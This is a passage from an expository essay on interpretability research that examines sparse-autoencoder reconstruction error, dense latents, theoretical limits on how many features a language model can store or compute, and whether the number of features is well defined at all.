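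$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x, \qquad x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

They then tested both formulas on another 97,000 vectors. The formula for size explained between 70% and 95% of the variation from token to token, and they report an overall figure of over 90%. The formula for the whole vector explained between 15% and 72%, and roughly half overall.

Missing features would make the size of the error predictable. Suppose each missing feature $i$ is either absent or present with a fixed strength $a_i$, and all the feature directions $w_i$ are perpendicular. The squared error on a token is then the sum of $a_i^2$ over the missing features present there. A single direction gives exactly this sum:

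$$a = \sum_{i \text{ missing}} a_i w_i$$

Engels and colleagues therefore think the error contains many features that the dictionary hasn't learned.

However, a dictionary can have predictable errors without missing any features. If every reconstruction were just the activation made 10% too short, the error would be $0.1x$, which a linear formula predicts perfectly. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short. Engels and colleagues checked whether this explained their result by comparing the predicted errors with the activations. The cosine similarity was about 0.5, but it would have been close to 1 if the formula were just correcting the length.

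### Error that falls with width and error that stays

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the formula predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They compared dictionaries of different widths at a middle layer of each Gemma model, with L0 held roughly constant. The widths started at about 16,000 latents and spanned multiple orders of magnitude. As width increased, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error stayed about the same share of the total variance. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, although they had fewer dictionaries to compare there.

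They explain this by dividing the error into three sources:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>N} x_i w_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

Dense($x$) is anything in the activations that a few directions can't capture, such as noise. Introduced($x$) is the error the dictionary makes on features it has learned. On this account, linear error consists mostly of missing features and Dense($x$), while nonlinear error is mostly Introduced($x$). In extrapolations of the curves, some linear error remained even at very large widths, so only part of it would come from features that a wider dictionary could find.

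To check whether the two kinds of error differ, they took a 16,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B in which both were about equally large, and trained a new dictionary on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear error may still contain many features.

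Both kinds of error also affect the language model's predictions, so the nonlinear error can't be dismissed as irrelevant noise. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, it reversed part of the increase in next-token loss that the reconstruction had caused, roughly in proportion to the error's size.

They also found that larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's errors by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's errors well, though less well when the widths were further apart. They attribute this to the dense and introduced parts of the error, which widening the dictionary doesn't remove. But missing features could produce the same pattern. If the larger dictionary finds only a few of the missing features, both dictionaries will reconstruct a passage full of rare concepts poorly.

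The medical dictionaries in *Resurrecting the Salmon* provide better evidence that missing features contribute to reconstruction error. They explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries, and their remaining error was less linearly predictable. One would expect this if a general dictionary's linear error on medical text includes medical features it has no latents for. But the medical dictionaries may just be better at representing features that both kinds of dictionary have.

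### Why missing features can look nonlinear

Some of the nonlinear error could also be missing features, because a linear formula can't fully separate them from the features already found. Suppose both groups are spread evenly over all directions and vary independently, and the missing features account for a share $q$ of the variance. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then $qx$. It explains only a share $q$ of the error, so the nonlinear error as a share of the total variance is

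$$q(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.2$, 80% of the error would be classed as nonlinear, although all of it comes from missing features.

Engels and colleagues ran into this problem with artificial data made by combining 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, some of which they treated as missing from an imaginary dictionary. The data had no noise and the dictionary made no mistakes, but their method still found nonlinear error, and it found the most when an intermediate number of features were missing. They consider random directions a poor model of real activations. The method worked much better on artificial activations built from a real dictionary's latents, where its estimates of the dense and introduced parts correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added to simulate them.

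The formula also gives a reason to doubt that missing features explain all of the nonlinear error. It predicts that the nonlinear error should fall from 21% of the variance to 16% as $q$ falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but in the middle layers of the Gemma models this error stayed about the same as the dictionaries widened.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a network can represent a feature as a direction even when no linear formula can recover it. They estimate that recovering a million features, with 100 active at a time, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. Language models often have around 4,000 dimensions, enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one, so "nonlinear error" may result from the linear formula rather than from the features themselves.

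### Dense latents

Some of the error may come from things the network represents very often. Dictionaries usually contain some dense latents, which fire on more than about 10% of tokens. These are hard to interpret, and researchers weren't sure whether they were artifacts of training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents reflect something in the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a dictionary, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents, whereas removing a subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the network's activations. Training longer didn't reduce their number.

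Several kinds of dense latent also have recognizable functions. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others make words that begin with a particular letter more likely to come next. Removing one pair of latents changed the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are mixtures of sparse features.

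Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, apparently because a latent's activation can't be negative and it takes two latents to cover both directions along a line. Counting latents would therefore count each such feature twice.

One type of dense latent may allow a network to represent rare topics without a separate feature for each. The same pair of latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering the model along these directions often moved its writing towards the topic that the latent had tracked in that text. Sun and colleagues suggest that the directions may track whichever idea is currently active, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

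Sparse dictionaries are badly suited to signals that use many directions at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers a signal spread evenly over about $k$ perpendicular directions, with one latent for each. If only $K$ latents can fire, the share of the signal they capture is at most about

$$\frac{K \log k}{k}$$

For a fixed $K$, this approaches zero as $k$ grows. A dictionary could thus have a latent for every direction and still have a large error, because too few latents can fire at once.

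### Continuous features and imperfect encoders

Continuous features can cause a similar problem. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that if a multidimensional feature has more dimensions than latents firing for it at once, the dictionary has to tile it with many directions. The remaining error then comes from a feature that already has latents and may be very common.

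The encoder could also cause some of the error. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the simple encoder in a standard dictionary can't always find the best combination of latents, even where a more thorough search could. Engels and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the directions of the Gemma Scope dictionaries fixed and searching for better latent activations for each input. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

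Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion on artificial data. A careful search recovered the active features almost perfectly when they gave it the true directions. The same search fell short when it used the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned, because many of them were substantially wrong. The dictionary is therefore probably a bigger problem than the encoder. If the same is true of language models, some of the reconstruction error comes from badly learned directions for features already in the dictionary, and that part of the error doesn't add to the feature count.

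Persistent reconstruction error doesn't prove that the network has nonlinear features, since *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that correlations between linear features are enough to make a dictionary learn bad directions.

### Error size and the number of missing features

Even if all the error came from missing features, we couldn't tell from its size how many are missing. One missing feature that occurs once in 1,000 tokens adds as much to the average error as a million equally strong missing features that each occur once in a billion tokens.

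The usual percentages can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But about 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, because a few entries in the activation vectors were enormous. Outside that direction, the dictionaries left 33% of the variance unexplained. If $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

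$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{reported unexplained share}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen this ratio was about 890. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, the error outside it fell by about a third, even though the same number of latents were active per token. The error can therefore change a lot for reasons unrelated to how many rare features there are.

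A low error is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues ran an easier test than their long-tailed one, making all 3,200 artificial features equally common. A BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. An ordinary TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features, so this failure isn't inevitable. On real language models, their partly random baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained dictionaries.

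The mismatch can be even greater when some features occur only alongside others. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data with this property. The dictionaries reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but none recovered all the features. They kept the error small by spreading the features over many latents. About ten times too many latents were active, and the learned directions typically had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 to the closest true feature.

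Low error is more informative when researchers measure it on a particular feature. Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if a dictionary accurately reconstructs every point of a continuous feature, it must have directions that capture the feature about equally well. Low average error over ordinary text doesn't guarantee this for a rare feature, so researchers would need to collect examples of the feature and measure the error on those.

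## How many features a network could hold

We can't infer how many features are missing from reconstruction error, but a network's size limits how many it could have. A layer's activations are a finite list of numbers, each with finite precision. A layer with 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each has at most $2^{131{,}072}$ distinguishable states. A yes-or-no feature divides these states into two groups, and there are only finitely many ways to do so. The infinite lists of features that some power laws allow are therefore impossible in a real network.

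That limit is far too high to be useful, since the number of states alone has 39,457 digits. Considering what a network must do with its features gives tighter limits. The examples below use a model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 dimensions, about the size of Meta's Llama 70B models.

### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

If each feature has its own direction, the directions shouldn't overlap too much. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine similarity, positive or negative, that we allow between any two of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show how many directions fit by choosing them at random. In a space of $d$ dimensions, they set each entry of each direction $c_i$ to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ by a coin flip. The overlap between two such directions is an average of $d$ random signs, which is usually close to zero. A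 standard inequality gives

$$P\big(|c_i \cdot c_j| > \mu\big) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$$

Among $m$ directions there are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps too much is below $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. As long as this is less than 1, some choice of directions must work. The number of directions that fit is therefore at least about

$$m = e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

For 8,192 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 780 million directions. Raising the tolerance to 0.2 gives about $4 \times 10^{35}$, while lowering it to 0.05 gives only 167, fewer than the 8,192 directions that can be exactly perpendicular. At a fixed tolerance, doubling the dimension squares the number of directions.

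The formula gives a lower bound on how many features fit. Garg and colleagues also use a theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon that gives an upper bound. This upper bound has the same exponential form, but with an extra factor of $\log(1/\mu)$ and an unspecified constant in the exponent.

The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, implies that some pair in a very large set of directions must overlap by at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 here. Nobody knows how much overlap above that minimum a trained network tolerates, and small changes in the assumed value can produce almost any feature count.

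### Why reading features is harder than storing them

Small overlaps add up when several features are active. If $k$ features are active with strengths of up to 1, and any two feature directions overlap by at most $\mu$, the measurement along any one direction can be wrong by up to $k\mu$. With an overlap of 0.1, the error is at most 0.5 for five active features and at most 30 for 300.

We can set $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$. Then at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/(4k^2)}$ directions fit. The table uses 8,192 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the largest error bound that still distinguishes an absent feature from one at full strength.

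| Features active at once | Overlap allowed | Features that certainly fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 5 trillion trillion |
| 4 | 0.125 | 79 trillion |
| 5 | 0.100 | 780 million |
| 6 | 0.083 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 0.050 | 8,192, all exactly perpendicular |

This is the worst case, in which all the overlaps push the measurement the same way, but usually they partly cancel. With 300 active features and random directions, the typical error is $\sqrt{300/8192}$, or about 0.19. But if we count a feature as present whenever its measurement exceeds 0.5, about 0.45% of absent features will still pass. Among 34 million features, that is about 150,000 false detections, alongside 300 real ones.

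A nonlinear readout can recover features more accurately than a linear one. Shi and colleagues describe two yes-or-no features that point in opposite directions along a single line, so the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. One ReLU can recover the first feature from positive values, and another the second from negative values. The method fails only when both features are present. If the features are independent and equally common, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are.

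Garg and colleagues therefore separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a fixed measurement along some direction, called a probe, recovers each feature's value. They ask how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs to represent $m$ features if at most $k$ are active at once:

- With a nonlinear readout, $d = O(k \log(m/k))$ is enough for exact recovery. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.
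- With linear probes, $d = O(k^2 \log m)$ is enough for a fixed error tolerance.
- With linear probes, the layer needs at least $\Omega\big(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\big)$ dimensions, however cleverly one chooses the directions and probes.

The $O$ and $\Omega$ formulas leave out constant factors. In both settings, the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension. But with linear access, the required dimension grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, rather than in proportion to it.

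The proof of the lower limit starts with a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The responses all pass through only $d$ dimensions. If $d$ is too small, Alon's theorem implies that any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then shows that some probe must respond to at least $2k$ features other than its own. At least $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction, so activating them together makes the error too large.

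For a billion features with 300 active, setting the missing constants to 1 gives about 4,500 dimensions for a nonlinear readout and 237,000 for a linear one. The example model's 8,192 dimensions fall between the two. These figures are rough. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' estimates of 920 and 20,000 dimensions for a million features are also rough, and match the same formulas with constants of 1.

The lower limit also requires $m > 5k^3/\varepsilon^2$. With 300 active features and a tolerance of 0.5, it applies only above 540 million features. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where the number of active features is at most a modest multiple of $\log m$. For a billion features, $\log m$ is about 21.

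The result also holds for yes-or-no features read by a probe with a bias and a ReLU, the form of a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder. But the theorem requires the probes to work for every possible combination of $k$ features. A real network can fail this requirement and still have the features, if it reads them badly only in combinations that rarely or never occur.

Garg and colleagues also show that two features can have almost parallel directions and still be easy to read separately, because each probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the other feature's direction. They construct such a case by adding one large common component to all the feature directions and a different one to all the probes. A method that treats any two directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7 as the same feature would merge all of these features into one. The construction needs long vectors and fails if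 every direction and probe has a length close to 1.

### What it takes to compute features

A network also has to compute its features, and a layer has only as many probes as it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how neurons can share this work. In its task, a network takes $m$ yes-or-no features and computes the AND of every pair, a new feature that is present when both members of the pair are.

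The obvious way to compute the AND of each pair of inputs is to use one neuron per pair. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, so that it fires when at least two of them are active. The average output of the neurons connected to both members of a pair approximates that pair's AND. Other active inputs can also trigger these neurons, but the error is small if few inputs are active. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$, even when the inputs are in superposition.

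That leaves out logarithmic factors, which can be very large. Shi and colleagues point out that in the simpler version, where the inputs are not in superposition, the logarithmic factor for a million inputs is about 25 billion. Using a separate neuron for each pair of inputs would take 500 billion neurons. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that neurons can be shared than as a guide to how many features a model of practical size can compute.

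Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs linearly readable, even though the layer was not trained to compute them and later layers need not use them. A count of everything a probe can read would therefore include a huge number of accidental features.

For computations with many steps, extra layers correct errors before they accumulate. A network of width $d$ can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, or 740,000 for the example model, ignoring logarithmic factors. The required network width also grows with the square of the number of active features, so the guarantee is useless for a model with 8,192 dimensions and 300 active features.

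Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, obtain an upper limit by counting parameter settings. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, depending on how we set its parameters. A given list can appear in $m'!$ orders, and each order is a different function that needs its own setting. With $b$ bits of parameters there are only $2^b$ settings, so

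$$b \ge \log_2(m'!) \approx m' \log_2 m'$$

A network with a fixed number of layers, each an $n \times n$ matrix, and a fixed number of bits per parameter can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ features. A version of this limit also holds for networks that make mistakes on some inputs. Adler and Shavit give a construction that comes close to the limit when at most two inputs are active, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of active inputs.

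At 16 bits each, the example model's parameters total $1.12 \times 10^{12}$ bits. The exact version of the inequality then allows about 33 billion features across the whole model and about 45 million in a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. If the order of the outputs didn't matter, the limit for the whole model would rise to about 560 billion, because choosing half of all possible pairs takes only about two bits per chosen pair.

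Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes, but the theorem does not establish this for a trained model. As they acknowledge, the limit applies to the range of functions that a design can express before training, and a trained model computes only one of them. That function might have many features but need few bits to specify, because the features follow a simple rule, like the set of all pairwise ANDs. It might also have far fewer features than the limit allows.

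### How much knowledge fits in the parameters

Experiments give a more realistic figure for how much information training puts into each parameter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography included a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. They generated these details at random, so they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model needed to store the facts as accurately as it did.

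After seeing each fact 1,000 times, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, GPT-2-style models stored about 1 bit. Reducing the precision of the trained parameters to 8 bits made no difference, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that had seen the useful facts 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate, by Morris and colleagues, of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

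At 2 bits per parameter, the example model could store 140 billion bits. Each invented biography contains about 47 bits besides the person's name, spread over five independent facts. The working city is not counted separately because the employer determines it. The model could therefore store roughly 15 billion such facts.

A network could store many more facts than it has features. The dataset of 20 million people contains 100 million independent facts, but only about 1,100 different months, days, years, cities, universities, majors and employers. The names combine 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names. A model could in principle represent everyone in the dataset with about 2,900 features and store the connections between names and facts in its weights. It might instead form a separate feature for each person, and we can't tell which it does from the number of bits it stores.

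### The squared-dimension guess and the dictionaries

In a 2024 online comment on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader guessed that Claude 3 Sonnet might have about 67 million features. The reader reasoned that the number of facts a model can store seems to grow with the square of its residual dimension, the length of the activation vector passed between layers. The reader assumed that Claude 3 Sonnet was similar in size to Llama 70B, which has a residual dimension of 8,192, and 8,192 squared is about 67 million. On this view, a dictionary of 34 million latents was a reasonable size.

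The square does appear in Adler and Shavit's limit, but with a logarithm and an unknown constant, and that limit applies to a fixed number of layers. The guess also assumes the model reaches its capacity limit. Anthropic hasn't published Claude 3 Sonnet's dimensions. If the model had 12,288 dimensions, as GPT-3 does, the same rule would give 151 million features.

Another guess in the same discussion was based on how much information a model memorizes. If a 70-billion-parameter model memorizes 6 billion bits and each feature accounts for 12 bits, the model has about 500 million features. With Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 140 billion bits, the same calculation gives about 12 billion features.

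| Limit or guess for the example model | Number | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that certainly fit | 780 million | No two overlap by more than 0.1 |
| Ordered features from one square matrix | at most 45 million | The matrix can be set to compute any ordering |
| Ordered features from all parameters | at most 33 billion | The whole model can be set to compute any ordering |
| Facts stored | about 15 billion | 2 bits per parameter and 9.3 bits per fact |
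| Squared dimension | 67 million | Features grow with the square of the dimension |
| Memorized bits | 500 million | 6 billion bits at 12 bits per feature |

The largest dictionaries had about 12 million alive latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 15 million for GPT-4, both below every number in the table. But those models may be much larger or smaller than the example, and some of the latents may not match separate features.

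Olah argues that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, which would imply more than a billion. The limit for one matrix is lower than that, but it doesn't rule out a billion features, because those in a middle layer can depend on the parameters of all the layers before it. A model of this size has room for a billion features, but it could also store billions of facts using far fewer features.

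## Whether the number of features is well defined

The limits on how much a network can hold differ partly because they apply to different things, such as directions, computed outputs and stored facts. Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word may refer to: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a trained dictionary, or a component of a circuit (a part of the network that helps produce some behaviour). Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

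### One network, several counts

A small hypothetical network shows how much the definition matters. Its inputs are coloured shapes labelled with a day of the week. There are three colours, three shapes and seven days, so there are 63 possible inputs, all equally common. Each colour and each shape has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a separate plane, so the network uses eight dimensions.

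*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. On this definition, the network has at least 13 features, one for each colour, shape and day. But "blue square" and "red on a Tuesday" are interpretable too. If we can either specify or leave open each of the three attributes, and must specify at least one, the number of properties is

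$$(3+1)(3+1)(7+1) - 1 = 127$$

This still leaves out "weekend" and "not red". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds a causal test: strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept. The test would exclude properties that the network ignores, but it might not exclude combinations such as "blue square", because pushing the activations towards both "blue" and "square" would probably change how the network treats blue squares.

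Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, whether or not people can understand it. By that definition, the network would have $2^{63}$ (about 9 quintillion) yes-or-no features, one for each way to sort the 63 inputs into "yes" and "no". They tentatively preferred to define features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This definition allows for features that people don't understand, but we can't apply it to the example without knowing how large is large enough. A big network might dedicate a neuron to each of the 13 values, or to each of the 63 combinations.

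If features are directions, eight are enough to describe every activation vector, provided their strengths can be negative. Giving each value its own direction takes 13 directions. If every direction that points to the circle counts as a feature, there are infinitely many.

One could instead count the variables that later layers use. If they use the exact colour, shape and day, the count is three. If the network only has to detect blue squares at the weekend, the count is still three, but the variables are yes-or-no ones for "blue", "square" and "weekend". If no later layer depends on colour, only shape and day remain, and the count is two.

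A further option is to count the elements of the shortest description. Sharkey and colleagues mention minimum description length, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down, as a possibly better training target than sparsity. In the example, we have to write down the dictionary once and then record which latents fire on each input. With 16 bits per number, a direction in eight dimensions takes 128 bits. A dictionary of $n$ latents, $k$ of which fire on each of $T$ inputs, therefore takes

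$$128\,n + T \log_2 \binom{n}{k} \text{ bits}$$

Three dictionaries can describe the same inputs. The first has 13 latents, three of which fire on each input. The second has 16, nine for combinations of colour and shape and seven for days, and two of them fire on each input. The third has 63, one for each combination of colour, shape and day. The dictionary of 13 gives the shortest description for up to 306 inputs, the dictionary of 16 for up to about 6,500, and the dictionary of 63 for more than that. So the feature count rises with the amount of data, although the network hasn't changed.

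The best number of latents also depends on the code. If the code uses the fact that each input has exactly one colour, one shape and one day, it needs only 5.98 bits per input with the 13 latents, the same as with the 63. Latents for combinations then save no bits, so the 13 are the better choice however much data there is.

| Definition of a feature | Number in the example network |
|---|---|
| Any yes-or-no function of the input | about 9 quintillion |
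| An interpretable property of the input | 13 single values, or at least 127 with combinations |
| A direction | 8, 13 or infinitely many |
| A variable that later layers use | 2 or 3, depending on the task |
| An element of the shortest description | 13, 16 or 63 |

### What a single true count requires

Leask and colleagues require a canonical set of units to be unique, complete and atomic, and a feature count could go wrong if the set fails any of these conditions.

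The number of features is not well defined if two equally good sets of units have different sizes. Different sets of the same size would still give a single count, just as a plane has infinitely many possible pairs of axes but always needs two. The count could therefore be unique even though dictionaries trained from different random seeds can share as few as 30% of their latents. Those comparisons can't show whether it is unique, because the experimenters gave both dictionaries the same width.

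Whether a list of features is complete depends on which inputs one considers. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that dictionaries trained on pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on text in a chat format have them. A list could therefore be complete for web pages but not for conversations. If one considers all possible inputs, most are random strings of tokens, and it isn't clear what would count as a feature on them.

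The hardest condition is that units must be atomic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as fundamental units that can't be disentangled into simpler factors. But it's often unclear which of two concepts is simpler. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "dog" and "greyhound" could both be simple. If the "dog" direction is the average of the breed directions, the geometry is consistent both with describing a greyhound as a dog plus something specific and with describing a dog as what the breeds have in common.

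Elhage and colleagues think "cat" and "car" are features in some important sense, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" are mixtures. The algebra doesn't favour either pair, since adding the two mixtures and halving the result gives back "cat". Sparsity favours "cat" and "car", as most people would want, because most text about cats doesn't mention cars and so needs one active unit with the original pair but two with the mixtures. But sparsity also favours nine latents for coloured shapes over six for single colours and shapes, and there most people would want the six.

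Splitting latents into parts doesn't reveal a lowest level either. Leask and colleagues chose to give their meta-SAE 2,304 units. It split a latent for Einstein into units for science, German things and so on, but a smaller meta-SAE might have split those units further.

An old philosophical problem also gives reason to doubt that concepts divide neatly. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, applies what Jerry Fodor called the residuum problem. Suppose the meaning of "red" consists of "colour" plus whatever distinguishes red from other colours. That second part already picks out only coloured things, so "colour" seems redundant. It is similarly hard to say what is left of "greyhound" without "dog". A network can subtract one vector from another, but the remainder may not match any property we could list as a feature.

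### Continuous features

The circle of days is a problem for all three conditions. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah notes that if every ray from zero through such a circle counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many features, or absurdly many given the finite precision of real activations. None of the rays is special, so it may be more natural to count the whole circle as one multidimensional feature.

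Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature. If nothing ever falls between the points for the seven days, seven separate features that happen to lie in a plane would describe the network just as well. However, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday could also come from adding their vectors, in which case the network might only be representing that a text mentions both days.

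Grindrod points out that activation space is continuous, so there is always another direction between any two features. He doesn't think this makes the number of features infinite, because we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between the latents for salt and air conditioning systems. That seems right for most pairs, though he allows that some meanings, such as "tall", are probably continuous. His argument relies on intuitions about human meanings, and we would need experiments to find out whether a language model uses the halfway point as a distinct feature.

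### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which he considers well supported, is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Many researchers also assume monosemanticity, meaning that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together, the strong version and monosemanticity imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Smith calls this view the strong feature hypothesis and thinks it is probably false.

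One of his objections is that a network might have variables that don't correspond to anything in the text. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a clear function but doesn't describe the program's input or output. If a language model had a direction like this, a researcher who looked only at the text that activates it might dismiss it as noise, and a catalogue of interpretable features would then be too short.

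A latent's meaning may also depend on context. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested more specific roles. One could count such a latent as a single feature or as a separate feature for each role.

Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player might look up an explicit rule for how knights move, but something then has to apply the rule. If applying a rule always required another explicit representation, the chain would never end. At some point the system must behave correctly without a separate representation of what it knows, which Dennett calls tacit representation. In a later review of his post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong",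 and he now thinks this regress argument was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

The argument is convincing against the claim that a catalogue of features could explain everything a network does. The catalogue could still have a definite length, since a network could have exactly 10,000 features, with the rest of its knowledge stored in its weights. But the argument makes it harder to infer the number of features from what a model knows, as Olah did with San Francisco's coffee shops.

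In a comment under the post, Smith also says the stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to imply a set of true features that a wide enough dictionary should converge to, perhaps with a sudden change in the scaling curves. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The dead latents in Conjecture's artificial data are a partial exception, but Conjecture had built that data from a fixed list of directions.

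Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic didn't know how to tell whether they had found all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, "if that's even the right frame!" They also had no principled way to decide how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for sparsity, and this choice affects which latents a dictionary learns.

### Features and the meanings of words

Grindrod mainly asks whether features could be the basic parts from which a language model builds the meanings of words. If they were, researchers would have a natural list to complete, like the chemist's table of elements. He defends holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. On his account, a language model captures what "king" means through the word's closeness to others like "queen" and "prince".

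Dictionaries seem to count against this view because they rebuild each activation vector by adding up features. Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild something from pieces isn't enough to make them its natural parts. Suppose we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be interchangeable, and we could reassemble the words from a stock of them, but no column would be part of a word's meaning.

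Grindrod also looked at what latents respond to. In a dictionary for a one-layer model, only four latents contributed noticeably to the token "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to "-ing" endings, one roughly to first-person contexts, and one to verbs involving the body. Grindrod picked this example because it was unusually tidy, and even here most of the contribution comes from the "grow" latent. A random sample from Gemma Scope included latents for roofing materials, sports injuries and pilot credentials, which don't look like basic elements. Wider dictionaries probably make this worse, since a dictionary with tens of millions of latents has far more entries than the model has tokens in its vocabulary, and nothing forces those entries to be basic.

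Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words and belong to the same network of similarities. This undermines the idea that features are atomic, but he doesn't deny that they can be counted. He needs there to be finitely many, because he can't see how to draw a network with infinitely many nodes.

### Counts relative to a tolerance

One reply to all these problems is that a number can depend on how we measure it and still be definite once we fix the method. The length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the bends. The number of species depends on the rule for deciding when two animals belong to the same one.

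To count features, we could fix a kind of unit, a collection of inputs, a limit $k$ on how many units may be active at once, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the average reconstruction error. The count is then the smallest number of units that keeps the error within $\varepsilon$. The limit $k$ is essential because without it a layer never needs more units than it has dimensions. In the example network, if the units are latents for single values or combinations of values and we allow no error, the correct count is 63 for $k = 1$, 16 for $k = 2$, and 13 for $k = 3$.

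This removes the contradiction between the numbers. It also means a count can be unique even if several different sets of units achieve it. Nobody can calculate the smallest number for a real layer, but any trained dictionary that meets the tolerance gives an upper bound on it.

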